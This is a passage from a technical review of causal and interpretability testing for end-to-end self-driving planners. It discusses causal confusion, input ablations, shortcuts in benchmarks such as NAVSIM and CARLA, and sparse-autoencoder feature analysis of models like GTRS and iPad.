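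Causal confusion means mistaking something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. Imitation learning is prone to it because one action affects the next observation. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so any trace of the previous action helps predict the current one. This correlation is reliable in the recordings, but once the model is driving, those traces come from its own actions, so it can keep repeating an early mistake. The typical symptom is that adding an input improves the model's predictions on recordings but worsens its driving.

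De Haan and colleagues produced this symptom deliberately in video games by showing the player's previous action as a small number on the screen. In Pong, the network that received the number predicted the expert's moves better than one that didn't, but won fewer points. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which two identical networks learned to drive in the game GTA V, one with a record of the car's past positions and one without.

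| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted better but drove worse, as expected from causal confusion. The collision counts varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 5.72 for that network. The two networks were also trained separately, so comparing them doesn't show what information the first one used from the history. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on one likely candidate, the previous action, and calls this form of causal confusion the copycat problem. A tester could check for it by editing the history given to the trained network so that the car appears to have been braking, and seeing whether the car brakes.

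De Haan and colleagues also developed a way to find the misleading input when nobody knows which it is. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible selections, too many to train a network for each. They therefore train a single network while masking a random selection of inputs, and tell it which ones are masked. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw a selection of inputs and let the network act with only those.
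2. Record the total reward for the episode.
3. Fit a linear regression that estimates how much each input adds to the reward.
4. Draw the next selection with a preference for inputs that seem to help, and repeat.

On two simple control tasks, the search took a few dozen episodes to select the true causes and leave out the previous action. It scores each input separately, so it could miss two inputs that help only together. It also works less well when each input mixes several properties, as camera pixels do. For the video games, the researchers first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers that were meant to represent separate properties. They did not try the search on a driving model, and on a real road the car would drive badly whenever the search tried a bad selection of inputs.

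In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead choose which inputs to mask by varying the starting state of each demonstration. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks an input that influences the expert. They, too, tested their method on simple control tasks.

### Cars that stay stopped because they are stopped

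In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) describe what they consider a case of causal confusion, found in CARLA. Their model plans from one camera image, the car's speed and a route command. In the training data, a stationary car, for example at a red light, almost always stays stationary for the next moment. Low speed therefore predicts no acceleration, and a model that learns this may fail to set off again after stopping. They call this the inertia problem. They counted it as the cause of a failed drive if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out.

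More training data sometimes made the problem worse. The most extreme result was in an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic, where the share of drives that ran out of time rose from 4% for a model trained on 10 hours of driving to 42% for one trained on 100 hours. The success rate fell from 91% to 55%. With familiar weather in the same town, the share of drives that ran out of time fell from 13% to 8%.

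Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed as an input because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving, which the model needs to know to judge when to brake. They also trained the network to predict the speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as free space ahead. In the unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to start moving again after stopping.

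The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers observed that cars stood still and that a remedy aimed at the speed input helped. They could have tested the explanation directly by giving the model a speed of 5 metres per second while the car was standing at a green light. If the model then planned to drive on, this would have shown that the low speed input was keeping the car stopped.

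### The ego status in nuScenes

The best-known ablation in this field concerns the nuScenes recordings. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) recount its history in *Driving on Memory*. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues introduced AD-MLP, a small network that achieved competitive planning scores using the ego status and the car's past path, but no images. In 2024, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* removed the past path as well, and the scores stayed surprisingly high. It also checked whether the planned paths stayed on the road, and found failures that had been missed by measuring the distance from the human path.

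Both networks learned to plan without a camera, so their scores show that a planner can do well on nuScenes using only the ego status. The scores do not show that camera models ignore their images. To find out what a camera model relies on, a tester has to change that model's inputs.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *CausalVAD* by giving false speeds to VAD-tiny, a camera model that also receives the ego status, and to CausalVAD, their own version of it. During training, CausalVAD estimates which part of its internal description of the scene only reflects the typical context, and subtracts it. The table gives each model's average distance from the human driver's path.

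| Reported speed | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| True speed | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 m | 2.84 m |
| One and a half times the true speed | 4.08 m | 3.26 m |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |

Both models rely on the reported speed. Tang and colleagues call this reliance a shortcut and conclude that their training reduces it. CausalVAD's errors grow by fewer metres, but when the reported speed is zero, each model's error grows to about nine times its original size, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. The difference between the models is largest at a reported speed of 100 m/s (360 km/h), far above any speed in their training data.

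A large effect of speed isn't necessarily a fault either, because where a car can be in three seconds depends on its current speed. A model that receives half the true speed should therefore plan a shorter path. The reliance is spurious only if the model uses speed in place of something it should detect. A tester can check for this by keeping the speed correct and removing a reason to brake, as Yang and colleagues did with pedestrians.

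### The target point that brings the car back to its lane

Many models for CARLA receive target points, which are positions spaced out along the route. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) investigated why scores in CARLA had improved so quickly. New models often differed from older ones in several minor components as well as in their main idea, so it was unclear which change had helped. The researchers found two biases that recur in nearly all the leading models and were critical for the progress.

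A driving model can have a strong tendency to steer towards the target point, which brings the car back to its lane if it drifts sideways. The model could recover this way without recognising the lane markings, because the target point is further along the lane, although an observer might reasonably think it had recognised them. But if the next point lies beyond a bend, steering straight towards it would take the car across the corner.

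The other habit is slowing down when the model is uncertain whether to drive on or stop, because its planned positions can be an average of the two. If driving on means covering 10 m and stopping means covering 0 m, the average is 5 m, so the car slows down although the model has selected neither option.

Jaeger and colleagues looked for better-founded alternatives to both habits and built them into a model called TF++. It ranked first on two CARLA benchmarks and beat the best earlier result on one of them, Longest6, by 11 points. These results suggest they had identified something important, but the redesigned model's higher score doesn't measure how strongly the earlier models relied on the target point.

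An intervention can test directly whether the target point guides the car. A tester would start the car a metre to the left of its lane's centre and run the model twice, once with the target point in its proper place and once with the point moved a metre to the left. If the car returns to the centre in the first run but stays to the left in the second, the target point is guiding it. A third run without the target point would show whether the car can return to the centre using its camera.

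### Ten inputs set to zero

In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) at Baidu changed the target point and nine other inputs of a single model, DriveInsight, which they built for the purpose. DriveInsight combines data from four cameras and a LiDAR into an overhead map of features. The simulator supplies the other nine inputs directly, including the true state of the traffic lights and a dense route with a point every metre.

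The researchers set one input at a time to zero and let the model drive in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation.

| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 99.3% |
| Dense route | 20.6 | 29.0% |
| Target point | 32.6 | 47.5% |
| Traffic lights | 49.7 | 81.6% |
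| Camera and LiDAR features | 51.7 | 80.8% |
| Current speed | 88.6 | 93.4% |
| Past speeds | 93.9 | 99.6% |
| Map | 94.6 | 99.8% |
| List of obstacles | 94.9 | 98.4% |
| Stop signs | 94.9 | 99.3% |
| Route command | 96.6 | 99.1% |

The top five inputs clearly matter, but the order of the rest means little. Removing the route command raised the score by 1.3 points, so differences of about that size may be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that the map, the command, the stop signs and the obstacles are insignificant for the plan. For obstacles, this is misleading, because zeroing the obstacle list leaves them visible to the cameras and the LiDAR. The result shows only that the model can do without the list. The score without any ablation matches the model's result on a set of 32 routes of just 70 metres each, which suggests that the ablations were tested on those routes, where some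 inputs may hardly have been needed.

The researchers then edited inputs instead of removing them, and got quite different results for the route. Moving only the target point or only the dense route hardly changed where the car went. When they moved both together, the car followed, even in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road. If each input can make up for an error in the other, it is puzzling that zeroing either one ruined the drive. This may be because zeros aren't neutral. If the model receives positions relative to the car, a target point of zero lies at the car itself, as if it had already arrived.

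Editing the speed input provides part of the missing test for the inertia problem. When the model always received a speed of zero, it planned very short distances and the car crept forward as if it were just setting off. When it received 10 metres per second, the car sped up but still avoided obstacles. A low reported speed can hold a car back by itself, at least in this model, although the car crept instead of standing still. Changing a green light to red made the car brake before the stop line. Li and colleagues describe these results in words and don't report how often each occurred.

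They also calculated how sensitive the plan was to a small change in each input at each moment. By this measure, the map mattered most at junctions and bends, although removing it had barely affected the score. Both results can be correct, because the first measures the effect of a small change at one moment, while the second measures the effect of removing the map for a whole drive, when other inputs can compensate.

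In closed-loop tests without ablation, DriveInsight scored 95.3 on the short routes, slightly more than the best earlier model in the comparison. On ten routes of about a kilometre each, it completed every route but scored only 66.6, against 71.9 for the best competitor. The ablation findings therefore come from a competent model.

Li and colleagues show which of ten listed inputs DriveInsight needs. This is useful for debugging, but it falls far short of turning the black box of end-to-end driving "into a white one", as they claim. The camera and LiDAR features count as a single input, which would include any unlisted feature such as a shadow or a facade. A model that had learned to brake for mailboxes could therefore produce the same table. DriveInsight also receives the true state of the traffic lights from the simulator, so its heavy reliance on that input is weak evidence of how a model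 that has to find the lights in its camera images would behave.

### Driving from memory

NAVSIM's designers removed easy scenes so that a model could no longer do well using the ego status alone. *Driving on Memory* tests whether a model can still do well without seeing the current traffic. Löwens and colleagues at Bosch replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a leading camera model, with features stored from earlier drives through the same place. These features contain the road layout and hints of how crowded the place usually is, but nothing about the current cars, pedestrians or traffic lights.

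The replacement works in four steps:

1. Run DrivoR's image encoder on the training recordings and store its output with the car's position and heading.
2. During a test, find up to ten stored views within 20 m of the car, each from a different drive.
3. Add to each view where it was recorded relative to the car, and compress it.
4. Give the result to DrivoR's planner in place of the camera features.

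The researchers trained the planner further with these memories, for five passes through the NAVSIM data, so that it could adapt to the new input. They compared the result with the original DrivoR and with a version that planned from the ego status alone, without camera input or memories. Each row of the table uses its own benchmark's score, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Camera | Memories | Neither |
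|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM, nuScenes scenes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On both versions of NAVSIM, the memories recovered about nine tenths of the score lost by removing the camera. NAVSIM resists the older shortcut of using only the ego status, with which a simple network scored 66.4 on the first version. But combining the ego status with knowledge of the road largely overcomes that resistance. The second version was meant to be harder and has traffic that reacts to the car, yet the gap in score between the camera and the memories is no wider there.

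Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which the memory model stopped at a red light or a crosswalk it couldn't see. In most of them, the human driver had already begun to brake when the test started, so the ego status showed that the car was braking and the memories showed where to stop. The model also drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense. This avoids many collisions in a test that lasts only four seconds, though its main drawback was slower progress.

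This shortcut works much less well on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. Its cars start from a standstill, so the first ego status provides no information, and its routes are long enough for errors to build up. The memory model completed 21 of 220 routes without a violation. In the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, it scored 28.2, compared with 64.5 for the camera model. But it completed all five routes in one type of scenario, where a vehicle merges onto a highway, by always slowing down before the merge.

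Closed-loop testing isn't enough by itself. HUGSIM runs in closed loop for up to a minute, but its nuScenes scenarios come from only 12 mostly straight routes, and even the model with neither camera nor memories scored within 8 points of the camera model. RealEngine inserts road users that weren't in the original scene. The memories hurt performance overall in those tests, but there were only 21 of them.

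Two checks support the researchers' interpretation of the NAVSIM results. With a detailed map instead of memories, the planner scored 86.6 on the first version of NAVSIM, so road layout alone accounts for most of the effect. The researchers also trained the camera model without recordings from Pittsburgh and tested it there. Its score on the second version rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7, so its results don't seem to come from memorising the test locations.

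These results don't show that DrivoR ignores traffic when it has a camera. The memory model is a retrained variant, and its scores show how little NAVSIM rewards responding to current traffic. The original DrivoR might respond to every pedestrian and gain only two or three points for it.

### When the blank itself causes the change

The main objection to ablation is that a blanked input may be unlike anything in training. If a model swerves when its camera image turns black, the cause may be the unfamiliar image rather than the missing information about the road. The test would then overstate how much the model relies on the camera, and the direction of the swerve could be meaningless.

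One remedy is to blank inputs at random during training, so that the model is used to missing inputs. De Haan et al. and Li et al. both did this. *GABRIL* (2025) describes a method called OREO that similarly hides whole objects in the training images. But this training also teaches the model to drive without each input, so a tester who finds that it relies little on the speed input can't assume the same of a model trained in the usual way.

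With realistic substitutes, the model needs no special training. The tester can replace the camera image with one from another drive, or report half the true speed instead of zero. Each input then looks normal by itself, but the combination may not. If the image is frozen while the reported speed is 10 metres per second, the street stays still even though the car should be moving through it. An image of the same street on another day fits better, which is an advantage of the memories that Löwens and colleagues used.

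Retraining without the input removes the problem of unfamiliarity, but a retrained model's performance also depends on the random seed. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model 12 times with different seeds and found that the success rate in traffic could change by up to 42%. A difference between one model trained with the input and one trained without it may therefore be due to chance, so a careful tester would train several of each.

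For a single trained model, the most practical check is to withhold the same input in several ways. Suppose a model plans to stop for a pedestrian, but plans to drive on whether the tester replaces the camera image with a black image, a frame from the same street on another day, or a frame from a different street. The strangeness of the black image is then unlikely to explain the change in plan. If only the black image changes the plan, the tester has learned how the model responds to black images, but little about what it was using in the original scene.

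## Searching the model's internal features

Withholding the camera image tests everything in it at once. Researchers can divide the scene more finely by looking at the numbers that the model's layers pass to one another. A program can collect the patterns that recur in these numbers, and nobody has to decide in advance what they might represent. In 2026, two groups did this with end-to-end driving models, each believing it was the first.

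### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

For each scene, a layer of a neural network produces an activation, a list of numbers that represents the scene and is passed to later layers. Each position in the list is called a neuron. A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. The usual explanation is that the network represents more patterns than it has neurons, and that each pattern has its own direction, a particular mixture of neurons. These directions are the model's internal features, and a sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find them.

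Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of feature values $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimize the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present in the scene. An older version adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ to the error, which pushes most values to zero without a fixed limit on the number of active features.

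The autoencoder learns recurring patterns mainly because only 24 features can be active at once. If every feature could be active, it could copy the activation almost number for number without learning such patterns. Under the limit, it can reconstruct activations best by using directions that turn up in many scenes, perhaps one for a car ahead and another for a left bend, and nobody has to name these directions in advance.

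Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They cite an evaluation on 113 text classification tasks, where classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than classifiers using the raw activations. Those tasks involve known concepts, since someone has to tell the classifier what to look for. Autoencoders have done well on open questions, such as which topics predict how many people click on a headline. The search for unlisted driving features is a similar open question, although the paper's evidence comes mainly from text.

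An autoencoder can rebuild activations well without finding the features that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

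Both driving studies used TopK autoencoders, which is encouraging, but most of the features the autoencoders missed were rare. Missing a feature that appears on one street in a thousand adds little to the average error, so an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a direction for it, even if the driving model brakes hard whenever it appears.

### Putting a label on a feature

To label a feature, a researcher collects the scenes in which its value is highest and looks for what they have in common. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) did this for two planners, GTRS and iPad, in *Driving the Wrong Way*.

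*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents GTRS, which rates thousands of fixed candidate paths and 100 that it generates for the current scene, then selects the best. It predicts each part of the score separately, including collisions, traffic lights and progress. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that proposes a set of paths and refines them several times using image features from around the positions on each path. It gives each path a single overall score.

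Motzkus and Bernhard placed the autoencoder just before the scoring stage, where each candidate path has its own activation. For GTRS, they trained twelve autoencoders and chose one with 256 features, up to 64 of which can be active at once. They chose it partly because its features clearly represented speed, acceleration and the route command. This is a sensible check that the autoencoder preserves known information, but it doesn't test whether the autoencoder is good at finding features that nobody listed.

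Some labels were quite specific. Feature 162 responded to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene it was highly active but counted against the straight path that GTRS chose. A high value shows that a feature is present, but the feature may count against the chosen path or have no effect on the decision. Several other features responded to a car ahead, with different sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Colour is a good candidate for further testing because a red car ahead normally calls for the same response as a grey one. A tester could change the car's colour and see whether the plan changes.

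Motzkus and Bernhard also traced individual features back to the camera image and drew a separate heatmap for each. They warn that these maps can mislead. In GTRS, for example, the convolutional layers caused the maps to highlight the centre of the image, which could hide a feature's true source.

A convincing label is weak evidence by itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had randomised image classifiers. Automatically written descriptions could fit the resulting features about as well as they fit a trained model's features. Korznikov and colleagues instead restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values, and it scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. Neither driving study compares its results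 with those from a randomised driving model, so it is unclear how many of the labels depend on what the model learned in training.

### Changing a feature and measuring the effect

To find out whether the model uses a feature, a tester changes its value while the model is running. This is a form of activation patching. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect on a scene $x$ as

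$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $S$ the part that the tester changes, $\tilde{h}_S$ the replacement value and $M$ a measurement of the output. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), the part can be as large as a whole layer or as small as one neuron. In a driving model, $M$ could be the planned distance. If the plan covers 10 m in the original run and 16 m with the "car ahead" feature at zero, the effect is −6 m, so the feature was shortening the plan.

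A tester can replace a feature's value with zero, its average, or its value in another scene. Zero is less unusual here than a black camera image, because most internal features are zero in most scenes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) copies values from another run and measures how far the robot's trajectory moves. A tester can also amplify a feature to see whether larger values change the plan more. In each case, the decoder turns the altered feature values back into an activation, and the rest of the model runs normally.

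GTRS has several scores and 256 features, so Motzkus and Bernhard used circuit analysis to work out which features influence which scores:

1. Estimate the influence of every feature $i$ on every score $f_h$ from $\frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}(z_i - \bar{z}_i)$, where $\bar{z}_i$ is the feature's average value. The first factor is how steeply the score changes with the feature, and the second is how far the feature is from its average.
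2. Set each of the strongest candidates to its average value, run the scoring stage again and record the average absolute change in the score, $I_{h,i}$.
3. Keep the link between feature $i$ and score $h$ if $I_{h,i}$ exceeds a chosen share of the largest influence on that score.

The estimate is fast because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features. It can be wrong when the score doesn't change linearly, so the second step measures the change directly.

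### The car ahead and the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard applied this method to the group of features that respond to a car ahead. They expected links to the collision scores, but found links to every score. One of them, feature 58, influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. They attribute this to a correlation in the training data. A car close ahead often means traffic is queuing at a junction, so GTRS may have learned to treat the car as a sign of a traffic light.

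The second step is an intervention, so it is reasonable evidence that feature 58 affects the traffic-light score, but it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to matter. The third step compares each influence with the largest one on the same score, so every score keeps at least one link, even if nothing in the group changes it much. The researchers also used only the ten scenes in which each feature was strongest, so the links may be weaker in ordinary traffic.

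The link may have little effect on driving either. With the autoencoder in place and nothing removed, GTRS scored 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance on NAVSIM, so the benchmark contains very few failures that a faulty link could have caused. Taking a queue of cars as a hint that the light is red is also not necessarily a fault, since human drivers do this when a lorry blocks their view. It becomes a fault if the car ahead overrides a visible light. A tester could check this by adding a car to a scene with a green light and removing one from a scene with a red light.

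The results made more sense when Motzkus and Bernhard looked at paths that would hit the car ahead. For these paths, the "car ahead" features influenced the collision scores much more than they did for the path GTRS preferred. They could run this test because GTRS rates all its candidate paths, including those it would never drive.

### A rear camera without effect

Motzkus and Bernhard also removed iPad's inputs one at a time and checked which internal features changed. Removing the rear camera changed none of them, and the slope of the output with respect to the rear image was too small to measure. They conclude that iPad didn't need this camera for its training recordings, and suggest that other models trained on NAVSIM may have the same weakness.

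Another possible explanation is the design of iPad. The model looks up image features only around points on its proposed paths, which usually lead forwards. If no point falls within the rear camera's view, the rear image can't affect the plan. Training on more scenes with fast traffic approaching from behind might then make no difference.

The finding may not extend to all NAVSIM models. *Driving on Registers* (2026) shows a scene in which DrivoR, the camera model that Löwens and colleagues later ran on memories, crosses a junction with traffic lights while most of the attention in its scoring stage falls on the rear camera. The removal tests on PlanT showed that attention doesn't prove influence, but DrivoR's rear image at least reaches the scoring stage. Removing the rear camera from DrivoR would show whether it affects the choice of path.

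### Removing features 177, 59 and 71

The circuit analysis in *Driving the Wrong Way* suggested that feature 177 had a negative influence on several scores. Features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it and also influenced several scores. Motzkus and Bernhard removed all three features by setting them to zero in every scene, then ran GTRS on the NAVSIM evaluation data again.

| Measure | All features kept | Three features removed |
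|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.4963 | 0.5926 |
| Progress | 0.6378 | 0.5378 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.7457 | 0.8754 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.8943 | 0.9645 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.9179 | 0.9722 |
| Time to collision | 0.9004 | 0.9667 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The original GTRS, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524, so inserting the autoencoder lowered the score slightly, and removing the three features raised it above the original. These are benchmark scores, not GTRS's own predictions of its scores.

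Motzkus and Bernhard describe feature 177 as potentially malicious because of its effect on the scores, but they don't say what any of the three features responds to. The features may represent something spurious, such as a type of road surface, or a legitimate reason for GTRS to prefer longer paths, such as a clear road ahead.

The loss of progress makes the second possibility plausible. With all features kept, about a quarter of the paths left the drivable area, and each violation reduced the score to zero. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 16 in the average, so a drop of 0.10 in progress lowers the score by only about 0.03 in a scene without a violation. Almost any change that made GTRS choose shorter paths might therefore have raised its score. The researchers could have tested this by making GTRS select slower paths without removing any feature. If EPDMS had risen by as much, the gain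 from removing the three features would not show that anything was wrong with those features in particular.

The researchers also don't say which recordings they used to choose the features. If they used the same scenes that produced the table, part of the gain could be luck. Choosing the features on some drives and testing their removal on others would settle this, as long as no drive is split between the two sets, since neighbouring frames are nearly the same.

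The paper also does not report any random removals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated parts of the model as a control, and other results in *Driving the Wrong Way* show why GTRS needs one. Passing the activations through TopK autoencoders of different sizes, with no feature removed, gave scores from 0.418 to 0.552. The autoencoder with the lowest score still reproduced 98% of the variation, and the highest score exceeded the original GTRS's. Small changes at this point in the model can therefore move the score as much as the removal did.

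There are about 2.8 million ways to choose three features out of 256, but a few hundred random sets of three would be enough for a comparison, if limited to features that are active about as often as these three. If hardly any of those sets brought the score near 0.593, the three features would be worth investigating further.

### A planner with one camera

For *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built their own planner, which makes its internal features easier to study. The planner receives one front camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds and the route intent (straight, left or right). The motion and route intent enter through a single vector, the query. Four transformer blocks add information from the image to the query, and the planner uses the result to propose 50 paths for the next five seconds. It then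 predicts each path's average distance from the human driver's path and selects the path with the smallest predicted distance.

The planner is competitive on recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset, where its average distance from the human driver's path was 1.40 m, compared with 1.48 m for GTRS and 1.49 m for DrivoR. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 384 features, at most 24 of them active at once, on the query as it leaves the last block.

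The researchers then grouped features that tend to be active in the same scenes. The method uses neither speed nor route intent, but the four groups it produced were most active in slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns, respectively. The most active group matched the route intent in 98.3% of scenes.

Route intent is an input to the planner and is part of the query that the autoencoder reads. The 98.3% accuracy therefore checks that the autoencoder preserves known information, and it isn't evidence that the planner worked out the turn from the image. The accuracy is also high largely because most scenes had straight intent. It was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which implies that between 78% and 89% of all scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often.

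An unlisted feature is more likely to be among those that the grouping left out. Gagvani and colleagues excluded 125 features that were active in fewer than 0.5% of the 106,360 validation scenes, because they were too rare for reliable correlations. Of these, 44 were never active, but the other 81 were each active in between one and about 500 scenes. A tester looking for unlisted features could start with the scenes that activate those 81 most strongly.

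### How much comes from the image

The query includes speed and intent as well as the image, so the features might only reflect those two inputs. To test this, Gagvani and colleagues ran each of 9,000 images with all three intents and two invented histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving steadily at 5.96 metres per second. They then calculated how much of the variation in the feature values came from each input and from combinations of inputs.

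| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Ego history | 24.0% |
| Intent and history combined | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and intent combined | 7.2% |
| Image and history combined | 6.9% |
| All three combined | 4.4% |

In a combined effect, the way one input changes the features depends on another input. For example, a route intent of "left" may affect the features more at a junction than on a motorway. The image, by itself or in combination with other inputs, contributes to about a third of the variation. The other two thirds come only from intent and history, which fits the strong reliance on ego status found in the nuScenes tests.

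These shares depend on the inputs that the researchers chose. Comparing speeds of 5 and 6 metres per second, instead of a stationary car with a moving one, would probably have given history a smaller share. The inputs also had equal numbers of left, right and straight intents, unlike ordinary traffic. The shares measure variation in the features rather than influence on the plan, and a small change in one feature may make the car brake.

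### Edited streets and steered features

Gagvani and colleagues next edited the image while keeping intent and history fixed. An object detector listed the objects in each scene, a vision-language model proposed one edit from a permitted list, and an image generator made the edit. Of 1,000 scenes, 615 were edited. The edits included changing 193 lights from green to red and 95 from red to green, and adding 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs.

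In one example, changing a traffic light from green to red strongly shifted a few internal features, and the plan changed from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the plan. The paper doesn't report how often each type of edit changed the plan. Some edits went wrong, and in one scene the generator put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the street and deleted parked cars. The study lacks a negative control, such as a facade repainted by the same generator.

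The researchers then amplified individual features to see whether they had the expected effect. They set

$$z_i^{(\alpha)} = \max(0,\ z_i + \alpha s_i)$$

where $s_i$ reflects how much feature $i$ normally varies and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 2. For each feature they used the 64 scenes in which it was most active, and measured braking as the average planned deceleration. If a red light raises a feature, amplifying that feature should increase braking; if a red light lowers it, amplifying it should reduce braking.

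The direction was as expected in 61% of cases, against 50% for guessing. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, which matters because 61% could easily be luck with 50 cases but not with 500. The correlation between the feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Either way, a feature's response to a red light is a poor predictor of how amplifying the feature will affect braking.

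The features may still be related to stopping, because the researchers measured the two effects in different scenes, and several features may have to change together before the planner stops. A more direct test would be to run the red-light image from the edited pair with the values of the most affected features copied from the green-light run. If the planner then drove on, those features would be carrying the effect of the light.

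Some features had a consistent effect. Amplifying feature 137, for example, increased braking in all 64 scenes. But a feature's correlations in unedited scenes were a poor guide to its effect when amplified. The correlation and the effect had the same direction in only 40.3% of cases for how sharply the planned path bends, and in 56.7% for braking. Searching the internal features for correlations therefore has the same problem as searching driving logs.

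### Using the features to choose better paths

Gagvani and colleagues also tested whether the features are useful to the planner. They trained an adapter, a small extra network that estimates the planner's error in scoring each path and corrects the score. They left the planner unchanged, so it still proposed the same 50 paths. Two controls used the same adapter with a different description of the scene.

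| Scene description given to the adapter | Reduction in path error | Average rank of the chosen path out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | | 16.7 |
| Raw activation | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| Randomly initialised encoder, trained with the adapter | 2.86% | 16.1 |
| Autoencoder features | 3.44% | 15.6 |

The features did best, but the raw activation gave about 80% of their improvement. The full gain is about 5 cm on an average error of 1.40 m, and the lead over the better control is about 8 mm. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so a lead that small may be due to chance.

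The autoencoder calculates the features from the raw activation, so they can't contain information beyond it, although Gagvani and colleagues suggest that they do. At most, the features put the information into a form that a small network can use more easily. Every change in this study was open-loop, so nobody knows whether the adapter or the steered features would improve a whole drive.

### What the search adds, and features without a name

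Internal features can suggest edits that no test catalogue contains. In GTRS, the strongest examples suggested editing the colour of the car ahead, so nobody had to think of it beforehand. A trained autoencoder also takes little compute to run, so a tester can search months of recordings for the scenes in which a feature is active and test only those.

Internal features can also help locate a fault. When Yang and colleagues erased pedestrians and the plans hardly changed, the models might have failed to detect the pedestrians, or detected them but not used that information in planning. Suppose a tester finds an internal feature that is active whenever a pedestrian stands near the car's path. If amplifying it doesn't change the plan, the planning stage probably makes little use of it, and better detection would not help. If no feature responds to pedestrians, detection may be at fault, although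 the autoencoder may also have missed the feature.

Much of this is lost when a feature has no clear name. Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to label every feature. An engineer can still switch off an unnamed feature and measure the effect, but can't make a counterfactual pair of photographs without knowing what to change. The engineer also can't tell whether the model's reliance on the feature is spurious, since that depends on what the feature represents.

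A tester can try to name a feature by editing the scenes in which it is strongest. In a hypothetical example, a feature is active on streets with parked vans late in the afternoon. It stays active when the tester erases the vans but drops to zero when the tester removes the glare from the road. The tester can then add glare to other streets and see whether the car slows. If no edit switches the feature off, the tester can still flag the drives in which it is active and check whether they go worse than others. For features 177, 59 and 71, such a search might show whether GTRS is safer without them or merely slower, and on which streets it might need them.

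## How a candidate feature is confirmed or rejected

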